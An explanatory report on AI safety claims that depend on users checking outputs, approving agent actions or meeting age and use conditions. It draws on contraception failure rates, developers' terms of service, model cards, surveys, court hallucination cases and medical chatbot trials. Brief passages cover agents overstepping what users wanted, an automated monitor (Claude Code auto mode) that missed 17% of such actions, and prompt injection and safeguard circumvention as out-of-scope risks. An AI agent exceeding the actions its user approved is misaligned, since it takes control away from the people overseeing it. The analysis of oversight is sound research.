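# AI safety claims that depend on user behaviour, and how to audit their conditions

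## What is a safety claim that depends on how people use the system?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often call a system safe on the understanding that people will check its answers, watch what it does, be old enough to use it, or keep it away from certain tasks. Claude Code, a programming tool from the company Anthropic, is a simple case. It is an AI agent, a system that can take actions on a computer, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answer questions. For some time, its default setting was to stop before such actions and show an approval prompt, which asked the user to allow or refuse the action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this "keeps users safe", and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls it "a safe default".

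For that to hold, a good deal has to be true of the person at the keyboard. She has to read the command, understand it well enough to see what it would delete or send, notice when that differs from what she asked for, and refuse. She has to do this as carefully at the end of a long session as at the start, and she must not have switched the prompts off. The prompt guarantees only that somebody clicks. Anthropic raised the difficulty itself: people tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention, and users accept 93% of the prompts. (The 93% does not prove carelessness. Most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too.)

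A conditional safety claim states that a system is safe provided that people behave in a stated or assumed way. The behaviour the claim relies on is a condition of use, such as reviewing each action before approving it or being over 18. A system's intended use is the use its developer says it is suitable for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended use that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. European law also defines this term for its own purposes. Such misuse need not involve bad intent. For example, if a developer says to verify a general chatbot's medical answers, someone who asks it about a medicine and passes the answer on to a relative unchecked is misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

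A safety claim can reasonably come with conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving vehicle means a certain road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of the most advanced AI models typically looks beyond specific applications, for example at whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sided with the engineers in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will deploy the model. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model, while others belong to the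 product or its surroundings. This dispute matters less for a claim about approval prompts, because such a claim is about a product and a person together and so already includes its context. The open question is whether the developer has described that context accurately.

### Where the "intended use" field came from

AI developers usually state the intended use in a model card, a document that describes a model, its tests and its limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because they worried that companies were using models in medicine, hiring and policing with very little documentation. They proposed a card of one or two pages for every released model, with an "Intended Use" section that listed the primary intended uses, the primary intended users and the out-of-scope uses.

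Warning labels on food and toys, and similar disclaimers in the datasheets of electronic parts, inspired the out-of-scope entry. One of the paper's sample entries reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words). A programmer who builds on the model could enforce this condition with a line of code because it concerns the input. A condition such as "Check the answer before you act on it" is harder to enforce because it concerns a person's thinking.

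Later templates have kept the field and expanded it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has the same three entries and asks developers to list potential misuse under the last. *Building Trust* (2024) criticises the field for covering who should use a model and for what, but not how they should use it, which would include most conditions of use. None of these versions of the field asks developers to estimate how many people will depart from the intended use.

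### Perfect use and typical use

Contraception researchers handle the same problem by publishing two failure rates for each method, one for perfect use, which means following the directions every time, and one for typical use, which covers everyone who says they use the method, including those who forget, run out or make mistakes. The US CDC's page *Contraception and Birth Control Methods* gives current typical-use failure rates of 7% for the pill and 13% for the male condom. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) lists the published rates alongside results from its own study of 4,275 people in Utah. The table gives pregnancies per 100 users in the first year.

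| Method | Perfect use | Typical use | Typical use in the Utah study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Male condom | 2 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If 1,000 women start the year on the pill and all follow the directions, about 3 will become pregnant within the year. In ordinary use, about 70 do. A leaflet that gave only the first figure would be accurate, but its readers would on average underestimate their risk by a factor of 23.

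The two rates come from different kinds of evidence. Sanders and colleagues describe clinical trials as selecting their participants, paying them, reminding them to comply and monitoring them closely. The typical-use rates rest mainly on a national survey of ordinary users, and people answering such surveys may use the word "use" loosely. Trussell (2011) notes in *Contraceptive failure in the United States* that a woman may report using the pill although her supply ran out months ago. People who say they review what an AI agent does probably use the word "review" just as loosely.

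Typical use also depends on the setting. Participants in the Utah study got their chosen method free and on the same day, with a three-month supply of pills and free refills, and the pill's failure rate was 1.9%, compared with the typical-use rate of 7%. The study is limited because the researchers recruited at Planned Parenthood clinics in one state, only 52 participants chose condoms, and knowing that researchers were following them may have made participants more careful. Sanders and colleagues describe the result as perhaps a best case. Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to treat the typical-use rate as a fixed measure of human carelessness.

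### A formula for typical-use risk

The same reasoning works for any product with a condition of use:

R = p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0

Here p is the compliance rate, the share of relevant occasions on which people meet the condition. The perfect-use risk, r1, is the risk of harm on an occasion when they meet it, and r0 is the risk when they do not. The typical-use risk, R, is the risk of harm at the observed compliance rate.

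Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of a chatbot's answers contains an error that will hurt someone who acts on it (r0 = 0.01), and that users who check an answer catch 19 of every 20 such errors (r1 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000). When the developer says the chatbot is safe if people check its answers, the developer is referring to the risk of 5 in 10,000. If people check 30% of the time, R = 0.3 × 0.0005 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.00715, or about 72 in 10,000, which is roughly fourteen times the perfect-use risk. If they check 90% of the time, R is still 14.5 in 10,000. They would have to check about 95% of the time to bring R down to twice the perfect-use risk.

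Rearranging the formula shows where the gap comes from:

R − r1 = (1 − p)(r0 − r1)

According to Trussell, the gap between typical and perfect use depends on how hard a method is to use perfectly, which is reflected in (1 − p), and how unforgiving it is when people don't, which is reflected in (r0 − r1). A developer can work on either. An enforced condition, one that the product itself makes people meet, pushes p towards 1. The contraceptive implant is a rough parallel, since the user has nothing to remember once a doctor has put it in place, and its published rates for typical and perfect use are the same. (The Utah study found a higher rate for implants, possibly because it used birth and hospital records to find pregnancies that surveys miss.) Making the product less dangerous when nobody checks lowers r0, which helps most where compliance is poor.

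The formula can be hard to apply to real data because some of its terms may be unknown. For the pill, R is 0.07 and r1 is 0.003, but the compliance rate p and the imperfect-use risk r0 are both unknown. Trussell wrote in 2011 that of the four figures a couple would want, only the perfect-use and typical-use rates were available. If imperfect users had the same risk as people using no contraception, which Trussell estimates at 85%, a compliance rate of 92% would produce the observed 7%. If their risk were 20%, the compliance rate would have to be about 66%. Because both combinations produce the same typical-use rate, compliance has to be measured directly.

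r0 may also differ depending on who breaks the condition. About 40% of married couples in the United States who use no contraception, though they wish to avoid pregnancy, conceive within a year. Trussell estimates that 85% of current users would conceive within a year if they gave up their method. His estimate is higher because some of the couples who use no contraception know that they are unlikely to conceive. Similarly, many programmers who switch off approval prompts may work in isolated test environments where little can go wrong. If so, their accident rate would be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone switched the prompts off. A summary of contraceptive research on the Guttmacher Institute's website lists user characteristics such as age among the influences on effectiveness, which is another reason to expect both p and r0 to vary between groups.

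The result of a safety comparison depends heavily on which of these risks the developer uses as the baseline. Anthropic built an automated check, "auto mode", that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. In an early test, the check let through 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic judged this substantially better for people who had turned the prompts off, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic announced the check as the default on its individual and team plans, after tests in which it stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This time the stated baseline was typical use, meaning an average user clicking through prompts.

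### Four ways a condition fails

Compliance with a condition may be low because people don't know about it, can't meet it, don't bother to, or break it on purpose. The rate alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Ignorance is the easiest to fix in principle, since information may be enough. How common it is depends on the subject. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios based on reported incidents with AI. The participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as hallucinations, where a model presents something false as fact. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, for instance in how developers collect and use data. The survey covered failures rather than conditions of use, but it suggests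 indirectly that ignorance of hallucinations is often not the reason people leave a chatbot's answer unchecked.

Users who cannot do what a safety claim requires are easily mistaken for careless ones, and more warnings would not help them. A beginner who uses an AI agent because he doesn't know how to program cannot judge the commands it proposes, however long he looks at them. A person with a legal question and no money for a lawyer cannot follow the advice to consult one. In the Utah study, free pills and easy refills came with a much lower failure rate, so some of what had passed for forgetfulness may have been due to cost and access.

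Other users could meet the condition but neglect it. Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many approve them by reflex. The likely cause is the effort the condition demands, so asking less often may help more than asking more firmly.

Users who deliberately break a condition are not always malicious. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and most of those users presumably want to get on with their work. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, also breaks a condition on purpose. AI Snake Oil observes that such an email can look like any other, with the harm on the linked page, where the model cannot see it. Rewording the rules will not make fraudsters comply, so the developer has to enforce the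 condition, or others have to stop the harm later, for example with email filters.

### Supporting a claim or limiting liability

A condition on use supports a safety claim when the developer's estimate of the risk depends on people meeting it. Other statements about proper use have little to do with safety. For example, a clause that only limits liability determines who is responsible for the harm after someone ignores it. One way to tell the two apart is to consider what happens if nobody complies. Then p is zero, R equals r0, and a safety claim that relied on r1 no longer holds. The liability clause still protects the developer, who may need it most in this case.

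*Building Trust* recommends that model cards include a statement of scope, which excludes known problems that the producer cannot fix or does not intend to fix. It gives the example "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model will read.) Such a statement is candid and useful to a company deciding whether to build on the model, but it does not make the model any safer against prompt injection.

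The wording of a condition often doesn't show whether the developer relies on it for safety. "Check important information" might be the premise of a serious safety argument, a way to limit legal liability, or both. AI Snake Oil suggests that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because this would make accountability simple, with companies liable only when a model's safety guarantee failed. A conditional claim is convenient in a similar way, because any harm that follows a breach of the condition leaves the claim true as worded. The developer's conduct is better evidence of the condition's purpose than the wording is. A company that relies on a condition for safety has every reason to find out how many people meet it, and to change the product if few do, as Anthropic did with its approval prompts. If a company wants the clause only as a legal defence, it has less reason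 to look, because proof that most customers ignore the clause could weaken that defence.

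## What do AI developers ask of their users, and do users know it?

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account agrees to conditions in at least three documents. The main contract, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), incorporates the *Service terms* (2026), which add rules for particular features such as agents. It also requires users to follow the *Usage policies* (2026), which list the uses OpenAI forbids. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have a separate contract, the *Business terms*.

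Other developers divide their terms in a similar way. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual users of its assistant Claude, and its *Usage Policy* applies to everyone. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, part of an archive of online terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) are the equivalent documents for Grok, the chatbot of the company formerly known as xAI. Microsoft (2025) sets out its main conditions for the consumer version of its assistant, Copilot, on a single page. Meta lets downstream developers, people or companies that build products on someone else's model, use its Llama models under a contract. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* preserves that contract's clause on age.

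The conditions in these documents fall into six kinds. None of the companies identifies which conditions it relies on for safety, so the last column of the table is our judgement.

| Condition of use | Where it stands | Does a safety claim rest on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the output | OpenAI, January 2026: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy". Anthropic, October 2025: no reliance "without independently confirming their accuracy". Microsoft, October 2025: "Always use your judgment and check the information". SpaceXSI, October 2026: "conduct your own thorough research" | Yes, wherever people act on the answers, because the companies concede that answers may be wrong |
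| Supervise the agent | OpenAI, November 2026: "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Microsoft, October 2025: users are "solely responsible for those Actions" | Yes for agents that stop and ask for approval. Elsewhere the wording mostly settles who is to blame |
| Be of a certain age | Anthropic: 18. OpenAI and SpaceXSI: 13, with a parent's permission under 18. Microsoft: usually 13, sometimes 18. Meta's Llama contract, May 2026, in ConductAtlas: 18 | Partly. Some companies also limit what minors can see or do, which works only if they know who is a minor |
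| Avoid certain uses | OpenAI, November 2026: no "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". SpaceXSI, August 2026: no "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety or rights | Partly. OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor use, so they do not depend on goodwill alone |
| Do not get round safeguards | OpenAI, November 2026: no "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic, October 2025: no "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". SpaceXSI, August 2026: "Don't circumvent safeguards" | It should not. A safeguard has to work on the people who attack it |
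| Add your own safeguards | OpenAI, for businesses: "human review as appropriate". Anthropic, November 2026: review by a qualified person in high-risk fields such as medicine. SpaceXSI, October 2026: "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" | Yes for products built on a model, because the downstream developer controls the finished product |

Developers promise very little in their contracts. Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind about Copilot, and SpaceXSI declines to vouch for the "accuracy, safety, or legality" of what Grok does as an agent. Developers offer reassurance in other documents, such as OpenAI's usage policies, which include the line "We build with safety first" and are described there as one part of a broader system of protections. An auditor who wants to test a conditional safety claim may therefore have to take the claim from one document and its conditions from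 another.

### Conditions that are hard to measure or to meet

Some of these conditions are worded too vaguely for anyone to measure how often users meet them. OpenAI asks users of its agents for "appropriate" oversight, which includes reviewing the agent's actions and communications. Suppose an agent sends forty emails overnight and its owner skims ten of them the next morning. She has fully met the condition if it means checking a sample afterwards, but she has met it for none of the emails if it means reading each one before it goes out. Someone has to decide which of these OpenAI means before her compliance can be measured.

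Anthropic is clearer, but asks for more than anyone is likely to do. Its clause on checking covers every output and every action, so a user who asks Claude for a synonym should apparently confirm it in a dictionary. The clause also sits oddly beside Claude Code, where on individual and team plans an automated check now reviews the agent's actions by default. (The two don't strictly conflict, since the user can still inspect the result afterwards.)

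A rule in OpenAI's terms for individuals goes further still. It forbids using what OpenAI's systems write about someone in any way that could affect that person legally or materially, such as to make medical decisions. A father who asks ChatGPT whether his son's rash needs a doctor, and acts on the reply, seems to break this rule. Most people would call that ordinary use, and it is certainly foreseeable.

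Other conditions are ones that users cannot meet. SpaceXSI's consumer terms require safeguards, testing and monitoring, which would be reasonable in a contract with a bank building a customer service bot. But a seventeen-year-old using Grok on a phone can test it only by reading what it writes. The teenager's parents must also agree to the terms, and they must choose suitable settings if they use certain features with their children.

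The companies do enforce some conditions. OpenAI monitors for forbidden uses and can withdraw access, and it has pointed to its terms in court. Anthropic has a team that detects breaches of its policy. Licences for open-weight models contain similar bans, but their developers have no user accounts to close. OpenAI's service terms also give business customers a financial reason to comply, because the company covers certain copyright claims against them unless they disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. This incentive protects copyright holders more than users.

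Age limits have been enforced less strictly, at least in Grok's case. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, reports in *Grok by xAI* that Grok asked new users only for a self-reported birthdate and that the company did not enforce its rule on parental permission. A child could therefore appear to meet the age limit by entering a false birth year. The limits also vary more than the products do. ChatGPT and Claude are both general-purpose assistants, yet OpenAI admits 13-year-olds with permission and Anthropic admits nobody under 18. Differences in the companies' legal caution or protections for teenagers may explain this better than differences in how dangerous the products are.

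### Do people read the terms?

Evidence from other online products suggests that hardly any users know what AI developers ask of them. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small portion.

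People may open a document without taking it in. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this by inviting 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms included a clause on sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and another that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students' answers afterwards suggested that 98% had missed both clauses (*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 2020).

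Neither study was about AI, and the shoppers and students had little at stake. A hospital's lawyers presumably read a contract for medical software more carefully. But the two studies are probably a fair guide to how people read the terms of a consumer chatbot, which they can start using within a minute.

However, people can know a condition without having read it. In the survey by Li and colleagues, awareness of hallucinations was widespread, and a user who knows that chatbots make things up can work out that she ought to check a medical answer. She is much less likely to guess that Microsoft holds her solely responsible for whatever Copilot does at her request, or that Moltbook, a Meta-owned platform for AI agents, holds her responsible for what her agents do there (reported in the newsletter article *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*). Common knowledge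 therefore covers the conditions in the first row of the table fairly well but those in the second rather badly.

There is anecdotal evidence that Copilot's terms went largely unread. The version that took effect on 24 October 2025 contains the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Press coverage came in April 2026, after the line had been on Microsoft's website for more than five months. Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026) credits Reddit users with noticing it first.

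### When the advertising points the other way

People who haven't read the terms still form an idea of what a product is for, much of it from the company's marketing. Android Authority set the "entertainment" line beside a Microsoft advertisement that showed Copilot helping with new business strategies. Microsoft told Windows Latest that Copilot was for all use cases. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company also confirmed the wording needed updating.

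Part of the clash arises because Microsoft sells several products called Copilot. The terms in question generally don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software, and they restrict the consumer version to personal use. A business customer may therefore never have been subject to the line in those terms. In September, Microsoft (2026) clarified which versions of Copilot fall under its general consumer agreement, which suggests the boundary had been unclear.

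Even so, the line doesn't work as a safety condition, because the consumer terms contradict themselves. On the same page, Microsoft tells people to check Copilot's information before they "make decisions or act", which implies that they will use it for more than entertainment. Microsoft also offers shopping through Copilot, which it presumably wouldn't do if it believed the product was safe only as entertainment. The line makes more sense as a limit on liability, and Microsoft's readiness to change it after some bad publicity supports that reading.

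OpenAI's product names create a milder version of the problem. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. The same terms cover a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must verify its information and exercise independent judgement when they make decisions about a patient. The two can be reconciled if the clinician diagnoses and the software only informs, but that distinction depends entirely on clinicians actually doing the checking. The apparent ban on a use then becomes a condition on how carefully people carry it out.

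Marketing also affects how people typically use a product. If a company advertises a product for important work but its terms tell people not to rely on it for important advice, the advertising lowers the rate at which users comply with the terms. The company then has a weak case for calling that reliance misuse.

### Where system cards put the user

Developers make their most detailed safety claims in system cards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the argument from test results to the decision to release. Meta's report on its model Muse Spark is the most fully worked example.

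Meta tested the model before adding safeguards and found that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably reached the "high risk" category of Meta's own framework. It then added several layers of safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. That judgment covers only Meta AI, so another company could not rely on it for a different product.

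As Samadi reconstructs it, this argument does not depend on users behaving well. Meta attributes the drop in risk to its own safeguards, and the terms of use will not deter someone who wants help with a chemical weapon. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence about people who break the rules. Samadi writes that readers need to know how Meta tested the safeguards, how well they withstand deliberate attack, and what monitoring will detect after release. Counting the users who comply would add almost nothing, since a few determined people could do the damage.

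OpenAI took a similar position on its reasoning model o1. According to Samadi, OpenAI warned in the o1 system card that its test results were a lower bound on the risk, because users who prompted the model further, trained it further or built software around it might get the model to do more than the testers had.

The companies already plan for users who ignore the rules when the potential harms are gravest, but they are more inclined to leave users to deal with everyday errors. The clearest case of a developer accepting a residual risk because it expected users to guard against it is the approval prompt in Claude Code, where Anthropic's own figures were evidence against that expectation. The contracts in the table state what users must do but give no figures on how many do it.

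If a developer has not measured how many users comply with its conditions, it could assume that the rate is low until somebody shows otherwise. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. Before release, it could not determine whether the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so, as Samadi describes, it applied the stricter protections.

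### Risks in model cards and harms in the news

A much larger comparison, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, starts from 461,181 ordinary model cards, most of them from outside the big laboratories. The cards were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks or limits, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. The researchers used a language model to pick out the risks mentioned in the remaining 9,668 cards and sort them into categories, and checked samples by hand. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI, into the same categories.

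| Kind of risk | Share of risks that developers mention | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about what the model does and much less about what people do with it. The widest gap between the risks on their model cards and actual incidents is in malicious use, which accounts for more than 20% of the incidents but 4% of the risks. Most of those incidents involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Malicious use makes up 17% of the risks in academic researchers' publications, which is closer to its share of incidents. Developers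 seem to be paying more attention to misuse, as its share of the risks on model cards was about four times as high in 2024 as in 2022.

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The incidents involve every sort of AI, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray, while 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models. The maker of a small program for sorting product reviews has no particular reason to discuss deepfakes. Many developers also copy their risk sections from other model cards, although Rao and colleagues found the same shares for the two largest categories after removing the copies. The figures support the modest conclusion that developers as a group say little about deliberate misuse compared with how often it makes the news.

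Overreliance is rare in both columns, but a database built from news reports would miss most cases of people relying on unchecked answers. The victim of a deepfake scam knows that something has happened and may complain to the police or a newspaper, while someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because she trusted a chatbot may never find out that the answer was wrong. Academic researchers, who don't have to rely on news reports, gave overreliance and loss of agency 7% of their attention.

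Many of the cards do contain conditions of use. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that a model "should not be solely relied upon for real-time critical medical decisions", from which a hospital can at least learn what to avoid. They also quote a warning that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which is so general that it would apply equally to many ordinary tools.

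## Do people check AI answers before acting on them?

The most common condition of use is that people check a chatbot's answers, especially before an important decision. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. According to The New Times' summary, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI.

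The survey's 66% is a share of people, while the compliance rate is a share of occasions, so the survey doesn't show that two thirds of AI answers go unchecked. Suppose that everyone uses AI equally often and that the other 34% check every answer. People then check 93% of answers if the 66% skip one check in ten, but only 41% if they skip nine in ten. With the invented error rates from the earlier chatbot example, that is a range of about 11 to 61 harmful outcomes per 10,000 answers, so the survey leaves the typical-use risk very uncertain.

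Self-reports have other weaknesses. One person may count a quick reread as evaluating an answer, while another may count only checking it against another source. The figure for mistakes can include only those that somebody noticed, and people who never check are the least likely to notice. Studies of whether people would follow a health chatbot's advice also relied largely on stated intentions instead of observed behaviour, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*.

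Few people would tell a survey they were careless if they weren't, so the share who at least sometimes rely on unchecked AI output is probably no lower than 66%. That is enough to refute a safety claim that depends on people checking every answer, but not one that depends on them checking most answers. The survey also suggests that general suspicion of AI isn't enough to make people always check, since only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems.

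### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers ought to be better than most people at checking AI answers. They train for years in reading cases, they have a duty to the court to get them right, and a judge can fine them if they don't. They can also easily catch one common AI error, a citation to a case that doesn't exist, by looking the case up.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research because their limited subscription made federal cases hard to find. They filed a document relying on at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged them, they stood by the citations and handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

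Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

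These counts leave out many cases. With some exceptions, Charlotin lists a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge remarked on them. Coverage is better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In July 2025, when the database held 206 cases, Charlotin said he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News (2025)). He has since told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Both remarks could be right, because even if the database misses most failures, the total could be small compared with the amount of litigation.

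The database is also weak evidence of how many lawyers comply, because it doesn't include lawyers who find an invented case in a draft and delete it. Calculating a compliance rate from the 800 failures would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and that number is probably large. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The cases show that lawyers sometimes skip the check despite training, duty and the threat of a fine, but not that they usually do.

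Scientific papers allow a better count, because anyone can check the references in all of them, whether or not somebody has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. These were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. This is stronger evidence of missing checks than the court cases, because scientists are also trained to look up references and usually need only a minute to check one.

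Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to find. Hicks describes others that look like ordinary legal writing: a real case that doesn't support the point, a decision that a higher court has set aside, or an argument that gives away something the client needed. Catching the first requires reading the case, and only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to catch the last. Answers from paid specialist products need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before they answer.

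A lawyer can even file a correction without checking the AI's answer. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware decision of 13 November 2026. A lawyer learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. According to Brinsa, he led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not penalised. Few users would know more about the need to check AI answers, so ignorance can't have been the problem.

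### Lay people with medical questions

Checking is much harder for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a headache, and such questions are common. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

A randomised trial at the University of Oxford tested how well people do with AI answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms at home, choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario,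 and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The trial had four groups with 600 responses in each. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

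The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often a relevant condition came up at all.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the drop between the two columns seems to come from participants often typing only part of the scenario, even though they had all of it in front of them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Telling users to check the output doesn't address this problem, because the answer may be a good response to the incomplete description they gave.

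More went wrong after the model replied. Relevant conditions came up in at least about two thirds of conversations but reached only about one third of final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions.

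This matters for the perfect-use risk as well as the compliance rate. A developer who says a medical chatbot is safe if people check its answers assumes that checking catches most errors. These participants could weigh the suggestions, but that barely helped. Someone who checked more carefully, using a medical website, might do better but would still need to know which part of the answer to doubt.

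Some of the errors would have been almost impossible to spot from inside one conversation. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The second participant couldn't have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

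A few participants tested or corrected the model. One apparently held back some information and later used it to judge the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from mistakes. But two seemed to trust the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill, they were paid £2.25 each, and most of the medical conditions were common. Someone with real chest pain might take more care, or might panic and take less. The models also date from 2024, which is old for this field.

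### Has the gap closed with newer models?

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. In several cases in their own study, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario did not predict how real people would do.

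The most promising work since then has had the chatbot question the user. A doctor normally interviews a patient because the patient doesn't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old study of 80 new patients at a clinic, in which the referral letter and the interview alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Chatbots have tended to skip the interview. In a comparison by *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies to people's health queries. A version designed to ask for more information did so almost every time, and users preferred it.

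In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tested the idea on a much larger scale by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions before listing possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The participants had real symptoms, which makes this a more realistic test than the Oxford scenarios.

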